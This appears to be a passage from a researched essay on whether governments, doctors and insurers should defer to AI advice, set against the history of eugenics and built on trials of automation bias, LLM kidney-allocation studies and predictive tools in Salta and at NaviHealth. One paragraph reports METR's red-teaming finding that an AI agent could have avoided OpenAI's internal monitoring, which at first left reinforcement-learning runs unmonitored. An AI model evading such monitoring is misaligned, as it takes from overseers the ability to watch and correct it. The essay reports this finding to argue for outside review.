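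**The objective.** The government might want more births to pay for pensions, or it might want to help couples who want a second child but cannot afford one. In the second case, births that the parents did not want should not count as a success, and the nurseries may be the best option. An AI can point this out and predict which aim voters would prefer, but a correct prediction does not show that they have chosen well. Song Jian's ideal population for China was also a choice of aim.

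*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes obstacles to measuring the moral competence of language models. Moral judgements depend on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks. Testers can at least check whether the advice changes when they alter only a woman's income or ethnicity. A change would reveal a fault, but a model can pass this test and still give bad advice. Agreement with experts is also an unreliable test, because many eminent biologists in 1912 would have approved of much of Van Wagenen's list of the "socially unfit".

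Raz's *The Problem of Authority* examines what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz did not think being right was enough. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) identifies three conditions in Raz's answer. First, people must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by deciding alone. Second, deciding correctly must matter at least as much as deciding for oneself. Third, the authority must base its directives on reasons that apply to the people it directs.

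Accuracy helps only with the first condition. Whether to have a child is one of the clearest cases of a decision people should make for themselves. The advice to restrict contraception is also based on the government's wish for more births rather than the women's own reasons. Raz later added that people must be able to know an authority is legitimate, though Kirby finds other passages in Raz's work that conflict with this.

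According to Keren, a government can create a duty to drive on the left where nobody had one before, but an expert can only pass on reasons that already existed. So even a perfect forecast of 9,000 extra births does not give any woman a duty to have a child.

A defender of deference could reply that nobody has measured how well ministers choose objectives either. Hills similarly argues that doubts about a moral adviser's reliability apply equally to one's own judgement. If a system beats people at every task that anyone can score, it may well be better at some tasks that nobody can score, so a ministry has good reason to ask for its arguments and take them seriously. But better performance does not settle who is entitled to choose objectives, because voters can remove a minister whose aims they reject, and they never gave the system a mandate.

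### Breast screening in Sweden

In breast screening, these four judgements are much easier to separate, and most of them are uncontroversial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

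The system made forecasts that researchers could check against later diagnoses. The patient and her doctor both want to find a dangerous cancer early. The same woman bears the risk of an unnecessary biopsy and may benefit from an early diagnosis, so there is little need to weigh one person's interests against another's. Nobody has to force her to attend. A clinic that ignored this evidence because experts had once been wrong about heredity would leave cancers undetected for no good reason.

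The trial supports a fairly specific kind of deference. It tested radiologists who used AI, so it does not show that a hospital could do without them. A clinic with different equipment or patients might also fall under Lange's first ground for holding back. Finding more cancers is only a stand-in for longer, healthier lives, which patients care about most, and some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often more dangerous, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

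### From theorems to policy

Lange's paper cites a 2024 report that AI struggled with competition-level mathematics, but in December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old question was whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself, and the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

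A health minister should trust a system's advice somewhat more, at least on the forecast, if the system can follow a long argument and find the mistake in it. That ability would be useful for checking a population model. Such a system might well have flagged Song's assumption that Chinese women would go on having three children each for a century. Song's standing on population came from his missile work, but he was an able mathematician, and a ministry with better data and more critics could have made good use of his ability.

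Mathematicians, however, can check an AI's attempts and reject the bad ones, which ministries often can't do with policy advice. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that another AI result from that year, a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra, was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten. If it makes 50 independent attempts and a checker rejects the bad ones, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If the same system gives advice on birth policy with the same success rate, and nobody can tell good advice from bad beforehand, the government will probably adopt bad advice.

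A famous proof shows what an AI system can do at its best, but a minister needs to know how good its ordinary answers are. A proof also starts from a question that mathematicians have already agreed on, so it provides hardly any evidence about which objective a country should choose, and none about whom the state may compel. None of this means that AI systems are wrong about policy nine times out of ten.

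### Many tests and one repeated mistake

People can test an AI system thoroughly before relying on it, which they could not do with the eugenicists. A hospital can run a system on 10,000 old cases with known outcomes, and can submit the same case twice with only the patient's address changed. Nobody could have sent Goddard's fieldworker Elizabeth Kite to the same family twice, once in a clean house and once in a dirty one, to see whether her verdict on their intelligence changed. When testers find a fault, developers may be able to correct it in every copy of the system at once, whereas Davenport and Laughlin hardly changed their views in decades.

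But a fault that nobody finds is also in every copy of an AI system. Suppose doctors misjudge 5% of cases, independently of each other, and an AI system misjudges 2%. A patient who sees one doctor is better off if that doctor follows the system. If she sees two doctors who each use their own judgement, both will be wrong in only one case in 400. If both doctors follow the same system, the second opinion repeats the first, and both will be wrong in one case in 50.

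Eugenic doctors had this problem too, because many of them had learned the same false theory of heredity. With AI, it could affect thousands of clinics on the day they install the system. Using systems from different developers would help, though less if they were trained on the same data. Doctors could also form their own opinion before seeing the output, but they would need to stick to it when they had good reason, and experiments suggest this is harder than it sounds. Without such measures, doctors would rarely encounter disagreement from a comparably reliable source, which is Lange's third ground for holding back, even when the system was wrong.

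## How far do people defer to AI, and what do AI systems recommend?

People tend to say they trust a human's moral advice more than a machine's, but they may follow the machine's just as readily. Landes, Francis and Everett tested this in three online experiments with participants in the United Kingdom (*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, 2026).

### A laptop promised to an uncle

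In one of their dilemmas, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it could sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice in favour of either keeping the promise or taking the extra money. They then marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher named Frederick Shields.

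The first experiment had 189 participants and six dilemmas. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, and it made no significant difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from a philosopher or an AI. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, at 57.6 out of 100 compared with 51.1 for the AI.

The second experiment tested whether a bad record makes advice less persuasive. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and then saw its advice on the original dilemma. For some participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless answers. When one participant asked about teammates who were not doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated this version 71 points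 lower on a 100-point scale.

Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma. Answers after selfish advice differed from answers after altruistic advice by about 24 points among people who had seen useful answers, and by 29 points among people who had seen nonsense. This difference could be due to chance, but at 95% confidence, a bad record reduced the effect of the advice by no more than about five points. The case for deferring to a reliable system assumes that people will defer less to an unreliable one, but the people in this experiment did not.

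That would be reasonable if the advice contained good reasons, since a good reason is good whoever gives it. In the third experiment, 663 people all received selfish advice. One group saw the original reasons, another saw a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the facts, and a third saw absurd reasons involving sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. The first two groups moved 8.4 points towards selfishness on average, with no significant difference between them. Landes and colleagues' figures imply a shift of roughly 10 points with reasons and 7 without, so good reasons may have added a little. People who saw the absurd reasons moved 7 points away from selfishness, but the researchers had not predicted this in their registered plan and treat it cautiously.

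They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, follow it. A recommendation without reasons may instead prompt people to think of the reasons themselves, which is easy when the reason is an extra $100.

A ministry therefore should not assume that staff who say they distrust AI will resist its advice. But the experiments show little about how far officials would follow it. Participants had nothing at stake, and both answers were fairly harmless. A shift of 7 points on a scale may not change a decision. The researchers also chose the dilemmas for the last two experiments partly because the advice had already influenced people's answers to them. An official has a case file, colleagues and perhaps an angry claimant, which could make her more careful than a survey participant, though a heavy caseload could make her less careful.

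### Doctors with a wrong answer in front of them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, which is probably a much higher error rate than a clinic would tolerate.

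A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), found errors in both directions. In it, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing one with cited sources from a system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 171 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the system was right. The doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of these and kept a wrong one in 61. In another 48 cases the doctor was right and the system was wrong, and the doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of these. They missed 61 correct answers by deferring too little and lost 17 by deferring too much. By the same counts, a doctor who copied every answer from the system would have been right 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors who used their own judgement. This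 supports the argument for deference, at least for exam questions with a single best answer.

The doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited sources supported a wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that citations can mislead even doctors who check them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

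Showing how a system reached its answer may do more to prevent needless distrust than to prevent misplaced trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares two versions of the same model, one of which could use tools whose results doctors could verify. Doctors trusted roughly a quarter of the wrong outputs from each version. But they distrusted 52.9% of the correct outputs from the version without tools, compared with 4.6% from the version with them.

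Bad AI advice can mislead even doctors trained in AI. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly gave them either sound suggestions from ChatGPT or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted the suggestions, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

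Other trials found that doctors gained little from a model that performed well on its own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which access did improve doctors' scores, but doctors using the model still did not necessarily outperform the model alone.

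Behaviour in a real clinic may also differ from behaviour in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which is decent evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. They may have ignored the assessments, or the chatbot may mostly have agreed with what they would have written anyway.

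### Officials who shrug off the score

Child protection is the closest of these fields to the history of eugenics, because officials can act against a family's wishes based on a prediction. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial (sample size 4,681) in which some child-protection workers saw an algorithm's output while deciding which reports to investigate. Access to the output reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21% and also reduced surveillance of Black children. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm deciding alone, the reverse of what CORA's figures imply for dermatology. Based on notes from the workers' discussions, the reason seems to be that the algorithm shifted their attention to information that complemented it.

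Another trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 referrals of children in one American county over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not appear to widen.

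Elsewhere, officials have often made little use of such tools. The child welfare workers in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* did not object to algorithms in principle. But when a score differed from their own view, they tended to explain the difference away by saying the algorithm relied too much on past data and did not account for context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match the score. In the field experiment in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026), caseworkers at employment agencies did respond to predictions of how long people would be unemployed, but not in the way the agencies intended.

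*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal justice, finds that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their limited influence is not always a loss, since risk recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate in a randomized trial described in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made those decisions worse.

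People can also find an AI tool useful when it doesn't measurably help them. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight officials in Colorado draft follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits, with AI help in some weeks and without it in others. All eight found the tool useful, though they all said they needed to edit its questions. Across 788 drafts, it saved an average of four seconds, which could be chance, and reviewers who did not know which drafts had AI help saw no clear difference in quality. The officials were few and not randomly chosen, and the tool used a small language model that could run inside the agency's own secure system.

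None of these trials tested civil servants designing a policy, let alone a population policy. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, says civil servants who use AI to design policy may develop automation bias, and calls for more research.

### Kidneys and coin tosses

The harm that deference does depends on what the systems recommend. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 14 choices that people had faced in an earlier study. Each choice was between two patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependent relatives. Like most people, the models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependent relatives, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them.

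Answers also varied more between people than within a single model. About 17% of human answers were minority choices, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for eight of the models. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, the models rarely selected it. If every transplant centre followed the same model, a patient it ranked second would be ranked second at every centre.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found nearly the opposite. In their cases, a kidney could go to either of two patients, only one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. Among human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Models set to reason step by step did so 9.4% of the time, and models without this setting 24.7%. Most of the other answers were to leave the choice to chance.

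The models gave patients almost the same average rating for responsibility for the behaviour as people did, 4.43 out of 5 against 4.42. But they rated using the behaviour to decide who gets the kidney as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which nearly always gave the kidney to the patient with the clean record, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave it to the other patient about a fifth of the time.

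Hosseini and colleagues tested whether wording explained the conflict with the earlier study, but models still chose chance when the option was "flip a coin". They attribute the difference to the cases. Their two patients differed only in a harmful behaviour that did not affect how well the transplant would work. Perhaps models in the earlier study treated drinking as a sign of a worse prognosis, while models in this one ignored it because the prognoses were equal. The studies also used mostly different models, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, whether a model recommends a lottery or one of the patients could depend on a medical detail that a busy user might leave out.

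### A treatment that costs $2 million a year

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases in which two defensible actions served different values, such as the patient's welfare and the patient's own wishes. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases, and reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them. Every model favoured justice, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases that offered it. The largest group of these choices was classed as equal resource distribution.

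The study's definition of equality concerns whether a treatment costing, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited health budget. The heading is misleading because it suggests giving everyone the same share. Under the study's definition, a model could get credit for equality by recommending that a hospital refuse one very sick patient an expensive drug. That recommendation is not necessarily wrong, because a health service with a fixed budget has to refuse some treatments, but readers could easily mistake it for a refusal to rank patients.

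Zhao and colleagues also found that the odds of models choosing the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was making the decision as when a committee was. The researchers call this an authority bias, but they did not test it by changing only the decision-maker in the same case. Committees in these cases mostly dealt with scarce resources, so the models may have been responding to the scarcity. Nearly all the cases involving justice had a committee, which left too few without one for a comparison.

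### Reproductive advice under Chinese rules

Only one of these studies was about reproduction, and it tested whether models followed the law. For *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) wrote 986 questions based on Chinese rules on topics such as sperm banks and egg donation, and put them to eight models in mid-2025. An answer counted as risky if it contradicted the rules, got facts wrong or encouraged something unsafe or illegal. The rate of risky answers ranged from 3.75% for the large version of DeepSeek-R1 to 29.91% for a much smaller version. One of the best models encouraged an infertile couple to use sperm from the wife's brother.

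Another AI model did the scoring, and it was wrong about 10% of the time on each of the two safety criteria. The gap between 4% and 30% is probably real, but the scoring is too imprecise to establish that the best models give unsafe advice in exactly one case in 27.

Using such a test to judge whether advice is ethical raises a deeper problem, because the test can reward unethical advice. On a similar test based on Virginia's 1924 sterilization law, a model would have scored well for telling Priddy how to sterilize Carrie Buck correctly, and might have lost marks for telling him not to.

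All the models in three of the four studies date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then.

| Study | Models tested | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Haiku; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro; DeepSeek-V3 and R1; Gemma 3; Llama 3.3 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 12 from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4 Pro | up to 2026 |
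| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS; Claude Sonnet 4; Gemini 2.5 Flash; Gemma 3; Llama 3.3; Qwen3; Mistral Small 3.2; DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo; Claude 3.7 Sonnet; two sizes each of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5; Doubao; Jingyiqianxun, a medical model | 2025 or earlier |

### Would a model trade a person for a total?

These studies do not show a clear tendency to sacrifice individuals for a larger total, but they were not designed to find one. The lotteries in the study by Hosseini and colleagues may reflect respect for each patient, but a system that only maximized the total could also have tossed a coin, because both patients stood to gain equally from the kidney. The lotteries do show a reluctance to penalize people for past behaviour, which those who drew up the "socially unfit" lists did not share.

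The preference for younger patients fits both the aim of saving the most years of life and the view that a young person has had less than a fair share of life. Most people have the same preference.

The choices about expensive drugs come closest to sacrificing one patient to increase the total benefit, because one patient loses a treatment so that money is available for many others. Still, refusing to pay for a treatment is different from operating on someone who says no. When a patient's autonomy and welfare conflicted, the same models consistently put autonomy first, which is roughly what informed consent requires.

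None of the four studies addresses whether the state may force surgery on a capable adult for other people's benefit. A fairly simple test would be to describe a woman who refuses sterilization and then raise the number of people who would each gain slightly, from a thousand to a million to a billion. A model that treats her refusal as a constraint should give the same answer at every number.

A good result on that test would not guarantee good advice in practice. Zhao and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter and no explanation, and Hosseini and colleagues told them to respond as participants in a study. An official would instead describe a case in her own words, leave things out and ask follow-up questions. Hosseini and colleagues also cite research in which models' stated values differ from their choices in scenarios. Dickerson and colleagues moved a model's choices closer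 to people's by training it further on a small number of human decisions. A ministry that trained a model on its own past decisions could change the model's priorities in the same way, perhaps without intending to.

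## Would the checks that failed then work on AI advice now?

People affected by real predictions can sometimes appeal and vote afterwards, which patients can't do in experiments with doctors and language models. Officials, parents and insurers already act on algorithms' predictions of pregnancies, diseases and the length of nursing-home stays. These algorithms are much simpler than the language models of 2026, but the same kinds of checks apply to them.

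### A list of girls in Salta

On 11 April 2018, Juan Manuel Urtubey, the governor of Salta province in northern Argentina, said on television that technology could show years in advance, "with first name, last name and address", which girls were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. His Ministry of Early Childhood was working on the system with Microsoft.

*Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) describes how the ministry's agents visited homes to collect the data. They recorded the age, ethnicity and disability status of girls and women aged 10 to 19, and whether the bathroom had hot water. They collected nothing about boys or men, and apparently nothing about contraception or sexual violence. The system therefore could not distinguish a girl who needed contraceptives from one who needed protection from a relative.

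The ministry planned to monitor individual cases and draw up a personal plan for each. One official showed a journalist a file, opened at random, that listed a pregnant 16-year-old's medical treatments, her schooling and the water she drank. Nobody outside the ministry knows what happened to the girls it flagged, because it never published any results.

Eticas Foundation reports that the system had a false positive rate of 15%. If it also caught 86% of future pregnancies, and 100 girls in a group of 1,000 would become pregnant, it would flag 86 of them and 135 of the other 900. Only 39% of the flagged girls would become pregnant, so "predestined" was a bad word for them.

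Hagerty and colleagues see the project as a continuation of puericulture, a branch of eugenics that tried to improve Argentina's population by supervising mothers instead of sterilizing them. They point to Abel Albino, the founder of a charity involved in the project, who opposed contraception and said that the country needed "people of quality". But his part in the system is unknown, and preventing teenage pregnancies fits poorly with wanting a larger population. The resemblance in method is clearer, since Argentine officials had also inspected poor women's homes a century earlier. There is no evidence that the ministry forced any girl to do anything, but it kept intimate information on girls who had not asked for its help.

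### Choosing an embryo by its score

Polygenic embryo screening is a private choice. Couples having in vitro fertilization (IVF) can use polygenic scores to decide which embryo to transfer first. Each score adds up many genetic variants, weighted by how strongly each is associated with a disease. According to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), screening can cost $50,000 on top of the IVF, and companies say they have scored thousands of embryos. Some companies also predict height and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics predicts left-handedness.

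One of its customers, a tax accountant named Christian Ward, has type 1 diabetes and does not want a child to be "always thinking about their blood sugar". Families like his are the best argument for screening. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, estimate how much they might gain. Their model gives each embryo a liability to the disease,

y = s + g + e

where s is the polygenic score, g is the genetic risk that the score misses, and e is everything else, including environment and luck. A child whose liability exceeds some threshold gets the disease. The parents can choose only on s, and since embryos of the same couple share much of their inheritance, their scores differ less than those of strangers.

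The table gives three of the model's examples and one from *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an opinion by the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM). The last column is 1 divided by the reduction in risk.

| Disease and family | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Couples screened per case avoided | Source |
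|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, general population | 0.34% | 0.22% | about 830 | ASRM |
| Type 1 diabetes, one affected child and parents with high scores | 4.45% | 2.24% | 45 | Klausner and colleagues |
| Schizophrenia, one affected parent | 7.95% | 6.43% | 66 | Klausner and colleagues |
| Coronary artery disease, no known family history | 8.3% | 7.91% | 256 | Klausner and colleagues |

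A company could truthfully advertise the first row as a 35% reduction in risk, though the risk falls by only 0.12 percentage points. Klausner and colleagues also found that earlier estimates were too high because they assumed that every transferred embryo would be born. If half of transfers fail, a couple with five embryos has 2.5 possible births on average. When only one embryo would have survived, the scores make no difference.

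ASRM's committee says that clinics should not offer polygenic embryo screening outside supervised research. The scores come mostly from adults of European ancestry, and nobody can check the predictions until the children are grown. IVF has its own risks, and a gene that lowers the risk of one disease may raise the risk of another. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest. In *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, Herasight argues that its scores for 17 diseases are properly validated, but concedes that customers cannot interpret scores from companies that do not show their methods.

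James Tabery, who led the study of Utah's sterilizations, worries about what parents will expect of the child: "We paid for you to be smart." In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) shares this concern and wants policymakers to consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that begin late in life.

A couple who already have embryos and a diabetic child seem to have a good reason to use the scores, if someone has told them that 44 of 45 such couples will see no benefit. A fertile couple who go through IVF to lower a risk from 8.3% to 7.91% gain very little for the effort. Americans make a similar distinction. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* describes a survey in which nearly three-quarters of adults supported screening for health conditions, but only about a third supported it for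 traits unrelated to disease.

None of this is compulsory, so the main objection to the sterilization laws does not apply. It would begin to apply if a government or insurer penalized parents who declined, for instance by refusing to cover a child whose disease the test could have predicted.

### Sixteen days in a nursing home

American insurers have used an algorithm called nH Predict when deciding how long to pay for nursing care. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe how it predicts a patient's discharge date by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million past patients. Its owner, NaviHealth, has belonged to the insurer UnitedHealth since 2020.

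The algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress or go to the bathroom on her own. She spent her life savings on care. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

NaviHealth said the tool was only a guide and that coverage followed Medicare's rules. But Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing its goals. Because the prediction was based on an average, patients sicker than average could lose their coverage too early.

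Several former employees thought the algorithm itself was useful. For decades, nursing homes had kept some patients longer than necessary to bill for them, and many patients do better at home. A good prediction could help a family prepare, but the 1% target turned the prediction into a goal. NaviHealth could not force anyone to leave a nursing home, but a patient without savings might be unable to stay. This is closer to South Africa's refusal to provide HIV drugs than to compulsory surgery.

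### Outside reviewers

Critics found serious errors in eugenic research by 1913, but legislators could ignore them. In Salta, outside scientists were much quicker. In July 2018, three months after the governor's interview, the University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory (LIAA) reported that the developers had tested the system on data they had also used to train it. This is like grading students on questions whose answers they have already seen. *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), LIAA's critique, calls the errors "serious". The World Wide Web Foundation then urged the ministry to publish a technical report and document the system's impact, but the ministry did neither. According to Eticas Foundation, four other Argentine provinces and one in Colombia were negotiating to adopt the system despite the criticism.

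Reviewers of embryo screening have had a little more effect. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the American advertising industry's watchdog found Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal. That December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, the company still said it could offer predictions about intelligence.

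NaviHealth had published no study of nH Predict's accuracy by 2023. The Food and Drug Administration evaluates AI that doctors use to detect cancer, but at that time no regulator evaluated the tools insurers used to decide whether to pay for treatment.

The largest AI developers now give some outside reviewers much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask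 them to delay publication.

There is already some evidence that this kind of review works. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an AI agent inside OpenAI could have avoided the company's monitoring. It also reports that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its trial-and-error training (reinforcement learning) runs. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The right to publish matters a great deal, because Thomas Hunt Morgan's criticism of eugenics did little good in private letters. A delay of weeks before publication is tolerable, but less so if a ministry is already acting on the advice.

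These assessors mostly study whether a model is dangerous or escapes control. A ministry that asks the same model how to raise the birth rate would still need someone to review that advice, and neither agreement provides for that.

### Appeals and courts

Carrie Buck lost at every level partly because each court relied on the same evidence. Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020, eventually won her Medicare appeal. Her doctor had told her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks, but an algorithm predicted a 15-day nursing home stay, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon after that. She lost her first two appeals. A judge then found that the insurer had given no good reason for stopping and ordered it to pay in full. By then she had spent nearly three months in the nursing home and owed almost $40,000.

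Most patients who are denied coverage never appeal. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For every 1,000 denials, that means 180 appeals and 171 reversals, while nobody reviewed the other 820. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among those 820 is probably lower than 95%. But if even a quarter were mistakes, that would be 205 patients, more than the 171 helped by appeals.

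NaviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures are about admissions, and the review does not mention nH Predict, so they are better evidence about appeals than about the algorithm. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports a lower reversal rate on appeal, 36%, for long-term care hospitals. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of such care, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*.

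A successful appeal can also come too late or be followed by another denial. *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, from the nursing home trade body AHCA/NCAL, puts the average wait for a decision at six days, with 17% of patients waiting ten or more. Gary Bent, a retired physicist recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022, but NaviHealth issued a third denial within days, and that one stood. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis.

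Lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence, though Buck's lawyer never looked for any. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that a judge let two claims proceed because the court could settle them by reading the insurance documents. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 another judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of records about the algorithm. The company denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions, and the court has not yet ruled on that question.

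A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined personal data from several government sources to look for welfare fraud, without having to settle whether its predictions were right (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024, *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*). Linking the data violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights, so a more accurate SyRI could have had the same problem. American judges could have made this kind of ruling about sterilization, but mostly did not.

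### Consent forms

Under Utah's law someone else could consent for the patient, and in Sweden Maria Nordin signed because she saw no other way out of an institution. Couples who pay for embryo screening are in a much stronger position, because they can walk away and lose only a deposit. Their problem is understanding what they are buying, since a 35% reduction and a reduction of 0.12 percentage points can describe the same result. ASRM's committee argues that respect for patients' choices does not by itself justify selling a test whose value has not been established. That seems right as a rule for clinics, but it does not follow that a government should punish the couples.

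In Salta, consent played almost no part. Microsoft and Albino's charity built a related system, and a promotional video for it tells the story of a woman named Marta and her disabled son. The narrator says that Marta never asked the charity for help and that the software analysed the boy's data and produced an alert, which the video presents as an advantage.

Consent also does little for someone in Frances Walter's position, because the right to refuse an operation gives a patient no power over an insurer that will not pay for care she wants. She may not even know there is a prediction to dispute. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents such patients, said she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shared the findings with doctors and patients.

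### Voters

Indian voters ended the Emergency's sterilization drive in 1977 because millions of families had seen it or feared it. An algorithm's victims may have trouble finding each other. A woman who gets a letter ending her nursing care has no reason to think that thousands of others got the same letter, or that one formula set the dates when their care would end.

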